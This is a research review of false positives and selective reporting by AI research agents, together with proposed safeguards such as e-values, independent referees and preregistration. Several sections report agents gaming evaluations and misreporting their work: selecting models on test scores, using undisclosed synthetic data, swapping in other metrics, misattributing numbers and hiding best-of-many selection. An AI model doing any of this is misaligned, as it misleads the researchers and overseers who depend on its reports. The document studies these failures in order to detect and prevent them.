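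| Clients' use of market orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 120.2 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 | 248.5 | 11.5 |

The last four columns give the width of the range that contains the middle 50% or 80% of the estimates. Huang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2's estimates generally vary less than people's. This holds for five of the six hypotheses when comparing the middle 80%, but for only three when comparing the middle 50%. The clearest difference is therefore that people produce more extreme estimates.

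In a conference discussion of the paper, Donovan (2026) objected that the lower spread may partly result from comparing one model with many different people. He suggested comparing the model's spread with the day-to-day variation in one person's judgments, and adding models from other companies. Huang and colleagues tried three other OpenAI models and found similar choices, but this doesn't resolve the objection, given how much Gao and Xiao's Claude and Codex agents differed.

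People and agents also disagree about different things. All 158 runs measured change over time by fitting a linear trend in the main examples that Huang and colleagues analyzed in detail, market efficiency and clients' share of volume. Only about 35% of human teams did this. Nearly 60% of the teams averaged the relative change from one period to the next, and about a third trimmed or capped outliers. None of the runs did either. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents also all fitted a linear trend, but their instructions may have encouraged this by asking for an average yearly change.

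In the immigration data, Claude Code's specifications were about as varied as those of human teams. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) also conclude in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that agents capture much of the analytical variation among researchers, and their agents reproduced part of a disputed ideological gap between those teams. The range of methods agents use seems to depend on the task and the instructions, so the market studies don't establish that agents' methods are always more uniform than people's.

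Gao and Xiao suggest that the spread among agents is a plausible lower limit for the spread among people. They argue that people would also disagree wherever agents do, and that differences in training and incentives would add to the disagreement. The table has a counterexample in clients' use of market orders, where the middle half of GPT-5.2's estimates covers a range five times as wide as the middle half of the human estimates.

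Some of the AI estimates must be mistakes or use different units. A tenth of the runs reported that the fraction of client trades using market orders grew by at least 120% a year, but a fraction can't more than double every year for long. Human analysts also produced impossible numbers, including an estimate that clients' realized spread changed by about −6 million percent a year.

Huang and colleagues define "AI errors" as departures from the distribution of human results, without taking a position on which side is correct. They give an example in which the agents probably did better. They conclude that compounding average daily changes over a year biases the estimate downwards, which helps explain the extreme human results for market efficiency. GPT-5.2 avoided this bias by fitting a trend, so its results count as "errors" under this definition.

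The setup also prevented one kind of false positive. GPT-5.2 could not look at the data before choosing its analysis, so chance patterns in the data could not influence its choices, except when it repaired failed code. This is close to the situation in which Gelman and Loken's forking paths do no harm. The experiment therefore can't show how GPT-5.2 would behave if it could look at the data first, as Liu's agents could.

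### Why disagreement is not a false-positive rate

Let β be the true effect, β̂ᵢ the estimate from analyst i, and β̄ the average of n analysts' estimates. Then

(1/n) Σ(β̂ᵢ − β)² = (β̄ − β)² + (1/n) Σ(β̂ᵢ − β̄)²

The left side is the analysts' average squared error. The last term is their spread, which a many-analysts study can measure. The middle term is the error they share, which nobody can calculate without knowing β. Analysts who agree closely may therefore all be wrong by about the same amount.

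Analysts can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If a hundred economists had analyzed the data on Bertrand and colleagues' placebo laws with the conventional method, their results would have had zero spread, and all of them would have reported effects for the same 67.5% of the laws, even though none of the laws existed.

Analysts can also disagree while making no more mistakes than a 5% test allows. Suppose two of them run different but valid tests on the same null dataset, each with a standard error of σ. If their estimates have a correlation of 0.8 across many such datasets, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

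σ√(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.63σ

Two analysts' estimates from the same dataset will often lie more than half a standard error apart, and sometimes only one will be significant. Each analyst still gives a false positive on 5% of datasets with no true effect.

Verdicts leave the same uncertainty. Suppose the soccer question has a single correct answer. If referees do give more red cards to players with darker skin, then nine of the 29 teams missed a real effect and none reported a false one. If they don't, 20 teams reported a false effect. The share of false positives is either 0 or 69%, and the split between the teams is identical in both cases. (A team that says only that its evidence is too weak has not strictly made an error, even if the effect exists.)

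Disagreement can still prove that some runs are wrong. In the programming trial, the strong confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis 66 percentage points more often than the negative one. If the hypothesis is true, the negative persona failed to support it in at least 66% of its runs, and if it is false, the confirmation-seeking one wrongly supported it in at least 66% of its runs. This reasoning only works if both personas answered the same question, so it fails for the volume of SPY, where the agents split 90 to 60 and perhaps none made a mistake.

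In each of the four human projects, all teams analyzed the same dataset, so even a known null would not be enough on its own. A chance correlation in that dataset, like the one in shuffle B of the painkiller example, could mislead nearly every team.

### What a human error rate would require

None of the human projects compared here gave its teams data known to contain no effect, so they can't show whether Opus's 34% in Liu's experiment is higher or lower than the rate among finance researchers working on the same files would be. People may also report an effect whenever they think it more likely than not, as Liu's agents seem to have done, or they may apply a 5% threshold out of habit. Simmons and colleagues' 60.7% can't serve as the human rate, because it comes from a simulation of what flexible researchers could do.

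An experimenter could adapt the soccer project by shuffling skin tone among the players. Each player appears in many rows, one for every referee he met, so his new skin tone would have to be the same in all of them, just as each placebo law covered a whole state. The teams would also have to believe the data were genuine, which would be difficult with such a well-known dataset.

The larger obstacle is the labor required. Estimating an error rate near 34% to within 10 percentage points requires about 86 null datasets, since 1.96² × 0.34 × 0.66 / 0.1² is 86. Gao and Xiao estimate that Menkveld and colleagues' project took about 27 person-years, or two months for each of the 164 teams. At that pace, 86 teams analyzing one null dataset each would need about 14 person-years. Gao and Xiao's agents cost a median of $3.17 each for the independent stage, so 86 of them would cost about $270.

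Those two months covered six hypotheses and a written paper, so a simpler task would take less time. The experimenter could also give each team several small files, some null and some with a planted effect. But a team that knows some of its files contain no effect will probably be more careful than usual, which would make the measured rate too low.

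## Selective reporting and outcome switching by research agents

Nobody has measured how often human teams report effects in data known to contain none, but selective reporting has a human baseline because anyone can compare a clinical trial's registered outcomes with those in the published article. The same comparison works for research agents, which run a project from idea to finished paper and so decide which results to report.

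### The human baseline from clinical trials

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) gives separate counts for primary and secondary outcomes in its 67 trials, all published during six weeks of late 2015.

| | Planned | Reported in the planned role | Reported in another role | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes | 97 | 74 | 4 | 19 |
| Secondary outcomes | 818 | 450 | 1 | 367 |

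The articles also contained 365 new outcomes that the investigators did not declare as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. (*Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites earlier counts, which are slightly lower than these final ones.) Thirteen trials left out at least one primary outcome, and 58 of the 67 had some discrepancy that needed correction. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five published none.

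Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of whether investigators switch outcomes because of their results. It found eight relevant studies, in which switching favored significant outcomes in half of the trials. The reviewers considered this an underestimate because they often could not see every outcome the investigators had measured.

Goldacre and colleagues counted a switch as correct reporting if the article declared it, since investigators often have good reasons to change an outcome. They added two outcomes at the end of their own study and said that these were not in the original plan. The trial investigators declared only 13.7% of their new outcomes. An agent that reported only as well as the trials in leading medical journals would also leave out almost half of its secondary outcomes.

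### Reversing the test scores

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use language models to plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write a paper about the results.

The agents had to build a program that classifies sequences of colored shapes. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determines which sequences count as correct. Luo and colleagues invented the task so that no model could have seen it in training.

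Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They fit models on the training data, choose among them on the validation data, and measure the chosen model once on the test data. If they choose the model on the test data instead, its score partly reflects luck, as a result does when an analyst reports the best of several specifications.

Luo and colleagues tested for this kind of selection in three steps:

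1. They let the agent work on a project and took five of its attempts whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order.
2. They made a copy in which they reversed only the test scores, so that the best attempt on training and validation data had the worst test score.
3. They gave both versions to the part of the agent that picks the most promising attempt. They did this ten times per version for each of 20 projects.

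An agent that ignored test scores would choose the same attempts in both versions, apart from random variation.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 20.5% | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% | 2.5% | 15% |
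| 5 (worst) | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

After the reversal, AI Scientist v2 picked the attempt with the worst validation score and the best test score about half the time. Agent Laboratory changed less, but it still picked the attempt with the best validation score much less often than before. Only the test scores differed, so they must have caused the change.

The significance tests overstate the precision because they treat the 200 choices in each column as independent, although they come from only 20 projects. Agent Laboratory's 10% in the last row represents 20 choices, which could come from as few as two projects. The reversed scores are also odd. A researcher who saw a model do well on validation data and badly on test data might reasonably suspect a bug and set the model aside, but the test score of its replacement would no longer be a fair measurement.

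The experiment doesn't show how much this selection inflates published scores, which depends largely on the size of the test set. Suppose five models each have a true accuracy of 70% and independent measurement errors. On 10,000 test examples, each score has a standard error of 0.46 percentage points. The highest of the five scores is on average about 1.16 standard errors, or half a point, above the true accuracy. On 500 examples, it is 2.4 points too high on average.

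### Undisclosed changes to data and metrics

Smaller test sets are a realistic concern because both agents sometimes replaced the data they were given. Luo and colleagues found this while checking whether the agents trained on the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the agent had seen the test labels or had not used the supplied data.

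Luo and colleagues found no case of training on the test data. But AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five of 20 runs, scoring 100% in three. It had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two of 20 runs and disclosed neither case. In one, it created a synthetic dataset and wrote in its log that this would speed up training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, below its ceiling of 70%, so a reader could not have detected the synthetic data from the score alone.

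Another experiment comes closer to outcome switching. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to those with many different colors. They corrupted some test labels to lower one measure more than the other. In one version, a simple baseline program scored 68% on the shape measure and 71% on the color measure; in the other, it scored 67% and 62%. An agent that reported only the higher-scoring measure would be switching outcomes.

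Which measures Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on which one the instructions listed first. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where the corrupted labels lowered the shape measure more than the color measure. When the instructions listed the color measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape measure, and in all three the corrupted labels had lowered the color measure more. Outcome switching would produce this pattern, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21), since the agent omitted the color measure in three of the ten runs where that measure fell more and in none of the ten where the shape measure did.

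In 16 of 40 runs, AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure and substituted others, such as the training loss. Under COMPare's rules, each of these runs would have two missing outcomes and at least one new one. There is no evidence that the substitutes made the results look better. Luo and colleagues conclude that neither agent deliberately misused the measures.

AI Scientist v2 also made its task easier by choosing easier datasets before it had any results. Luo and colleagues asked it to choose four of 20 datasets for its experiments. When the instructions included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without those scores. Registering the plan would not prevent this, because the plan would already include the chosen datasets.

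### Papers with and without their logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot such problems. They used no human reviewers. For each type of problem, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had the problem. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| | Accuracy | Problems caught | False alarms |
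|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on test results, paper alone | 53.5% | 32% | 25% |
| Selection on test results, with logs and code | 70% | 67% | 27% |
| All four types of problem, paper alone | 51.4% | 47% | 44.3% |
| All four types of problem, with logs and code | 74% | 78.3% | 30% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so the papers alone were almost useless to this reviewer. The logs and code more than doubled the share of selection problems it caught, with hardly any more false alarms.

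The reviewer with logs and code would still be unreliable on ordinary submissions, because most of them presumably do not involve selection on test results. If 10 papers in 100 did, the reviewer would flag about 31, and only about seven of those flags would be correct. Some of the other results may not apply to real papers either, because Luo and colleagues inserted rare problems into the code and logs by hand.

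Shah presented the work at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver in May 2026. Library Learning Space (2026) summarizes the charges as making up data and running an experiment several times but reporting only the best outcome. The written study supports narrower claims. The agents used synthetic data and did not always disclose it, but the only reason the study quotes from a log is speed. The selection test used altered scores and did not follow results into finished papers.

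The developers did not dispute the findings, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were "worth taking seriously" and that such systems come with disclaimers that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, a co-author of the original AI Scientist paper, said the developers do not advocate publishing the output as is. Both leave the checking to the user. A user who reads only the finished paper has the same information as the Gemini reviewer without logs, although an expert might do better than Gemini did.

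Schmidgall later co-led a much larger experiment with better records, described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). Over twelve weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

### Numbers from the wrong run

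A ledger matters because a paper can attach a real number to the wrong result. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. The benchmark's reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 211 reported results from 18 submissions by hand and found support for 158. Of the other 53, 47 were misattributed, meaning they appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. The remaining six did not appear in the files at all. The sample over-represents easily traced numbers, and after correcting for this, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. One paper reported a baseline method's fidelity as the proposed method's. Another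 presented a single run's error as the average of three runs.

Searching the files for a reported number reveals few of these errors, since the number is usually there. In the samples, such a search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number, then measures how many words the entry's label shares with the sentence or table cell containing the number in the paper. It repeats this for ten slightly different decoy numbers. The program certifies the result only if the word overlap is high enough and greater than for every decoy.

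One paper, for example, reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the result. Another paper gave an encoder's result as 0.1000, a number that occurred 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify the result.

Of the 85 results that the program certified, 78 were traceable. But in the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues set aside for the final check, 19 of the 31 results that it did not certify were also traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human checkers, recognized nearly all of the traceable results but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

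The program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for the other seven agents. Astra's figure comes from only four papers. Opus 5.5's result depended heavily on the method of checking. The benchmark's reviewer rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The reviewer may have checked only a few headline numbers, which Opus reported correctly, while the program checked every number.

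Misattribution is a false report in the sense used for null datasets, but it need not be selective. An agent that copies numbers carelessly should make its own method look worse about as often as better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues classify the errors by where the number came from rather than by whether it favored the agent's method, but their 47 cases could provide a rough test. If each error were equally likely to favor the agent's method or not, between 17 and 30 should favor it. A much higher count would suggest selection.

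Traceability also doesn't rule out selection. If an agent trains a model 20 times and reports the best score, the program can certify that score because it comes from a real run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case in InnovationEval, a 2026 test of AI research by the research group Epoch AI. Agents carried out many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not permit. To catch this, a reviewer needs a list of every run as well as a link from each number to its source.

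### The closest test of outcome switching

No published experiment appears to have given an agent a null primary outcome and several null secondary outcomes, then checked what it reported. Some experiments come close. GPT-6 Luna reported a significant effect in nearly every null trial when asked for a "compelling" finding, but it could choose any outcome and had no primary one to abandon. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, one Claude Code run replaced its planned test after that test failed, but it had been instructed to favor the hypothesis.

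The closest experiment is in the appendix of *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026). Three Claude models received the finished results of two valid analyses, a primary and a backup. The strictest instructions set a fixed rule that the decision must follow the primary analysis, while the loosest left out which analysis was primary. The models could also refer the decision to a person.

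Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 rarely or never replaced a failed primary analysis with a backup that had passed. When the instructions named no primary analysis and the two analyses disagreed, Haiku referred 35 of 200 studies to a person, Sonnet referred 241 of 300, and Opus referred 198 of 200. When a sponsor added pressure, the order reversed, and Haiku referred the most.

This is encouraging, but the models had an easy task because they saw two results side by side and had to make one decision. An agent that runs its own analyses and writes its own report can switch outcomes just by leaving one out of the report.

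### Labeled exploration

Reporting a secondary outcome after the primary one fails is not misconduct. Unexpected results are often worth following up, and a rule against mentioning them would waste data. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into programs, did this openly. Its plan listed eight secondary analyses and stated that none could change the study's verdict. When the main test failed, the paper reported them as "a characterisation of a null, not a rescue of it".

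A useful label for an exploratory result includes the number of outcomes tested. Readers can tell from the word "exploratory" that they should be cautious, but they need the number to correct for multiple testing.

### Designing an outcome-switching test

Suppose an experimenter simulates trials of a sleep app that has no effect on any outcome. The plan names sleep quality after eight weeks as the primary outcome and lists ten independent secondary outcomes, including reaction time. The agent receives the plan and the data and must write a report.

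At least one secondary outcome will be significant in 40% of these datasets, by the multiple-testing formula. The primary outcome will not be significant in 95% of them, so 38% will have a nonsignificant primary outcome and at least one significant secondary outcome. An honest report may also mention the significant result, so the experimenter has to score what each report discloses about it rather than count every report that mentions it.

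| What the report contains | Score |
|---|---|
| No effect on sleep quality, and no claim about other outcomes | correct |
| No effect on sleep quality; reaction time had p = 0.02, the only significant result among ten secondary outcomes | labeled exploration |
| A headline that the app improves reaction time, with the result for sleep quality further down | disclosed switch, uncorrected search |
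| Reaction time as the trial's main outcome, with sleep quality missing or listed as secondary | undisclosed switch |

The main measure is the share of reports in the last row, counting only datasets where the primary outcome was not significant but a secondary one was. The experimenter can discard the other datasets because the question is what an agent does in that situation, although discarding shuffles based on their results would distort a false-positive rate. As with false positives, it takes 73 clean results to bring the upper limit for the true rate down to 5%, and the experimenter would need to simulate about 192 datasets to get 73 of this kind.

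An agent may also leave out the primary outcome for an innocent reason, such as keeping the report short. To distinguish this from selective reporting, the experimenter can give a second copy of the agent the same file with the names of the two outcomes swapped, so that the significant one is primary. Suppose the agent leaves out the primary outcome in 30% of reports when it is null and in 3% when it is significant. Brevity would affect both versions equally, so the result must have influenced the choice. Luo and colleagues used the same logic when they reversed the test scores.

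Evaluators also need to score the logs. An agent that never tests the secondary outcomes cannot switch to one, so the absence of switching is weak evidence that it is honest. If the log shows tests of all ten and the report mentions only the significant one, the agent has hidden the other nine tests, even if it reports the primary outcome correctly.

Scoring by hand took COMPare's researchers between one and seven hours per trial, and the two errors they know of both involved outcomes that were worded differently in the article. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) tried to automate matching planned outcomes to reported ones. A majority vote of three small models reached an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 means finding every match and making no false ones. Simulated trials should be easier to score, because the experimenter can give the outcomes distinctive names.

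Some datasets should also contain a true effect on one secondary outcome, to identify agents that avoid outcome switching only because they never mention secondary outcomes.

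## Ways to lower the false-positive rate and what they cost

Liu's instruction to use a 5% significance level nearly eliminated false positives, but it also made the agent miss many real effects and still relied on the agent to apply the rule. Held-out tests, the Yes and Overlap checks, and the m-value all need extra data or many extra runs. Other remedies involve retraining the agent, having someone else give the verdict, or setting the analysis plan before anyone can try it out.

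### Training on simulated tasks

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to choose a suitable statistical test and report its p-value. The models were 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder.

The training tasks come from simulation programs that a language model wrote for 27 statistical methods. Each program generates a dataset and runs the matching method on it, and the resulting p-value and decision become the answer key. Miao and colleagues created 8,642 tasks by varying the story around the data, the sample size, the strength of the effect and whether the question includes a hint about the right method.

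The effect has three possible strengths, one of which is zero, so the training includes null datasets. But the answer key records what the reference test found, not whether an effect exists. If a third of the tasks are null and the tests are valid, about 140 null tasks have a key that records an effect. The agent earns full marks for reporting these false positives, which is reasonable because a perfect analyst would report them too. This training can remove errors that come from a bad choice of test, but not those that come from chance.

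The models first learned to imitate 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had reached the decision in the key. They then practiced by reinforcement learning, attempting each task eight times, and the training made the choices behind above-average attempts more likely. An attempt in the wrong format scored 0. Any other attempt scored

0.9 × exp(−|z(p̂) − z(p*)|) + 0.1 × c

where p̂ is the reported p-value, p* is the one in the key, and c is 1 if the decision matches the key and 0 otherwise. The function z converts a two-sided p-value into a number of standard errors, with a maximum of 5.

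In one task, which compares the response times of two groups of servers, the reference is a rank-based test suited to skewed data. It gives p = 0.018 (z = 2.36), while an ordinary comparison of averages gives p = 0.071 (z = 1.80). An agent that reports 0.071 and finds no effect scores 0.9 × exp(−0.55) = 0.52, more than half the marks, despite reaching the wrong conclusion. P-hacking scores lower. If the reference test on a null dataset gives p = 0.50 and the agent searches until it finds p = 0.04, it scores only 0.23. A p-value that is too high loses as many marks as one that is too low by the same distance on the z scale, so the training does not generally favor reporting "no effect".

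Miao and colleagues tested the result on P-Bench, their collection of 425 questions about real data from economics, biology and medicine. The reference answers come from published analyses or teaching materials, which they reran and had experts check. In the table, a p-value counts as inaccurate if it is at least 0.5 standard errors from the reference on the z scale.

| | Wrong or no decision, easy | Wrong or no decision, hard | Wrong decision or inaccurate p-value, easy | Wrong decision or inaccurate p-value, hard |
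|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-R1-14B | 12.6% | 34.2% | 35.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 21.5% | 48.5% | 58.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 41.7% | 35.3% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.1% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 73.7% |

Training clearly helped, but Fisher-R1 still reaches the wrong decision on about a third of the hard tasks. On the easy tasks, GPT-5.4 made wrong decisions little more than half as often as Fisher-R1, although Miao and colleagues say that Fisher-R1 outperforms it. The 2.5-point difference in the last column could easily be due to chance because there were only 222 hard tasks.

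None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because a wrong decision may be a false positive or a missed effect, and Miao and colleagues do not report the two separately. The answers to P-Bench also come from real data, where the truth is unknown. The paper has one clear example of a probable false positive. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in cancer data but still fitted an ordinary regression, and it reported a link that a rank-based test did not support.

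Much of the improvement comes from completing more tasks. When Miao and colleagues compared single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model before and after training, the share of tasks that failed for operational reasons fell from 43.5% to 8.5%, while errors in choosing a method fell only from 11.8% to 6.8%. P-Bench also tests one stated hypothesis at a time and does not assess corrections for multiple testing. The training therefore helps agents avoid unsuitable tests, but nobody has shown that it makes them less likely to search for a favorable outcome.

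Running the generator's null settings with new random seeds could supply the missing evidence with little extra work. The resulting datasets would be a planted-null test, and Fisher-R1's false-positive rate on them should be close to 5%.

### Evidence that stays valid after every look

An agent can test accumulating data every day and stop when p falls below 0.05. Even one extra test raised the false-positive rate in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, and daily tests would raise it much further. E-values keep the rate below a chosen limit no matter how often the agent tests.

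An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. If it reached 20 in more than 5% of null datasets, those datasets alone would bring the average above 20 × 0.05 = 1. An analyst who rejects the null hypothesis only when the e-value is at least 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

One way to build an e-value is to place bets. Suppose a forecaster claims to know whether each month's return will be above or below its median. An experimenter starts with a capital of 1 and stakes half of it on each forecast at even odds. A correct forecast multiplies the capital by 1.5, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.5. If the forecasts are worthless, the average multiplier is 1. After right, right, wrong, right, the capital is

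1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.69

It passes 20 after eight correct forecasts in a row (25.6), or after ten correct forecasts and one miss (28.8).

The experimenter can check the capital after every forecast and stop at any time, because no stopping rule can raise the average capital above 1 in a game that is fair at every step. If the experimenter stops when the capital reaches 20, worthless forecasts therefore have at most a 5% chance of ever getting there, a result known as Ville's inequality.

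The price is a slower verdict. An ordinary one-sided test of 11 forecasts, planned in advance, needs nine correct instead of ten.

The same idea can combine several tests of a hypothesis. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, describe a system called POPPER, which Kexin Huang and colleagues published in 2025. In POPPER, agents design a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail, convert each p-value into an e-value, and combine the evidence. A common conversion is

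e = 1 / (2√p)

which averages exactly 1 when every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Three tests with p-values of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03 then give e-values of about 2.2, 3.5 and 2.9, and their product is about 23. A single test would need p = 0.0006 to reach 20 by this formula.

Multiplying e-values is valid only if each one still averages at most 1 given the earlier results. An agent that ran nearly the same test three times on the same data and got p = 0.02 each time would multiply three e-values of about 3.5 and reach 44, although the second and third tests added almost no evidence. The tests therefore need separate evidence, and the agent must not use a test's data to choose that test.

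Fa and Culjak write that POPPER controls its false-positive rate and validates hypotheses about as well as doctoral-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time, but they give no error rates. They also cite a false positive from the POPPER paper, in which an agent can find a significant link between a genetic variant and a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell and take it as evidence of regulation that does not exist. No significance threshold prevents this mistake, because the statistical link may be real even though the interpretation is wrong.

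### A referee that the agent cannot influence

*Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) uses e-values to separate the search for findings from the decision to accept them. Its agents look for investment factors, which are characteristics that rank stocks by expected return. An agent may propose any factor. A fixed program, the referee, then decides whether to admit the factor to a portfolio, using only returns from after the proposal.

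Each day the referee calculates X, the correlation between a factor's ranking of the stocks and their returns. It then multiplies the factor's capital by 1 + λX, where λ is a stake it chose before seeing that day's returns. If the factor has no predictive value, the average multiplier is at most 1.

A threshold of 20 would be too low for an agent that proposes hundreds of factors. Qu and colleagues allow for 2,000 candidates, so the first factor needs a capital of 2,000/0.05 = 40,000 to enter. A worthless factor has at most a 1 in 40,000 chance of ever reaching that level, so the chance that any of 2,000 worthless factors reaches it is at most 5%. The threshold falls as more factors qualify, so ten factors can all enter once each has at least 4,000. With this rule, the referee keeps the expected share of admitted factors that are worthless (the false-discovery rate) at or below 5%.

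The correction makes the referee slow. Suppose a good factor has an average daily correlation μ of 0.03 with a standard deviation σ of 0.12. The logarithm of its capital grows by about

λμ − λ²σ²/2

a day. With λ = 0.8 this is 0.0194, so the factor takes about 154 days to reach 20 and 546 days to reach 40,000. For comparison, a single one-sided 5% test fixed in advance would detect the factor 80% of the time after about 99 days.

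Qu and colleagues compared their referee with three others, each with a common flaw, first on simulated returns and then on ten years of data from the CSI 500, a Chinese stock index. The factors came from a simple script, a bandit (an allocation algorithm), or a language model.

In the simulations, the strict referee admitted no false factors and did not reduce the number of true factors found. The other referees admitted between 0.26 and 0.85 false factors per proposal, whichever program made the proposals. Resubmitting rejected factors under new names got more false factors past two of the faulty referees, but none past the strict one.

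The table gives the results for four types of factor on the Chinese data. A campaign is one run of seven to ten years with about 490 proposals.

| Referee | False admissions per campaign, script | False admissions per campaign, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Tests each factor daily and admits it at the first p ≤ 0.05 | 86.2 | 37.4 |
| Lowers the threshold as a factor ages | 105.2 | 43.5 |
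| Admits every factor after 126 days | 196.0 | 78.0 |

A "false admission" here is an admitted factor whose average correlation after the proposal was below 0.015, the minimum that Qu and colleagues had set in advance as worth trading. Many of these factors may have had a small true effect, so counting them is not the same as counting false positives on null datasets. None of the factors that the strict referee admitted had a negative average correlation.

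The comparison also favors the strict referee because the days it uses to decide count toward the average. When Qu and colleagues averaged over only the days after admission, the strict referee's count under the script rose from 11.7 to 17.6, while the other counts barely changed. It still admitted 5 to 11 times fewer false factors than the others under the script, and 2.6 to 4.9 times fewer under the language model.

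Because the three faulty referees are easy to beat, Qu and colleagues added a more careful competitor, which waits 500 days, tests each factor once and corrects for multiple testing. By the original count, it made 16.4 false admissions per campaign, close to the strict referee's 11.7. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from judging factors on new data with a proper correction, which does not require e-values. With nine types of factor, many of them with small positive effects, the gap widened, with 41.4 false admissions for the competitor and 9.8 for the strict referee. Qu and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the strict referee's higher threshold.

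A referee that uses betting still has to check its assumptions about the data. When a factor's correlation on one day resembled that of the day before, the first version of the bet could exploit the pattern and admit factors with no average effect. In ten-year simulations with a day-to-day correlation of 0.4, it admitted 15.4% of such factors instead of the intended 5%. Subtracting the predictable part lowered this to 2.4%. The placebo laws showed much the same problem in a conventional test.

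The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows nothing about the returns the referee will use to judge it. A language model trained on text from the years those returns cover might know something about them. Qu and colleagues therefore claim the guarantee only for live use, and present the language model's historical results only as observed outcomes.

The referee's most expensive misses involved momentum, the tendency of rising stocks to keep rising. In the Chinese data, momentum's average correlation with the next day's returns was only 0.001, but it was profitable when a portfolio held the stocks for a month or more. In one set of runs, the referee that admitted everything held 892 momentum positions, while the strict one held six. Waiting longer would not fix this, because the referee was measuring the effect over the wrong period.

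Portfolios built with the strict referee also performed worse. Their Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) was 0.33 to 0.50 after costs, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for portfolios that admitted everything. The median wait for a true factor was about 500 trading days (roughly two years), and some factors stopped working before they could contribute. The competitor that waited 500 days also built better portfolios than the strict referee, largely because it admitted a different mix of factors.

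Markets produce new data every day, but the survey used for the immigration question ended in 2016, so a referee for that question would have to hold back part of the existing data or wait for a new survey.

### Registering a plan for a model not yet released

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, works because they can't try out the plan on the data first. That protection disappears when the data already exist and a language model can analyze them in minutes. In a single day, a researcher can try 20 sets of instructions, register the best one and run it again to "confirm" the result. The registration would be accurate except that it would leave out the other 19 attempts.

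The problem also arises when a language model only labels data for a later test, for instance by judging which of two texts is more hostile. The wording of the prompt, the output format and the sampling settings affect the labels, so a researcher can adjust them until the result is significant. Baumann and colleagues studied this practice in 2025 and called it LLM hacking.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose four steps:

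1. Develop the procedure on existing models.
2. Register the exact prompts, settings and analysis, along with a rule that defines which future models qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

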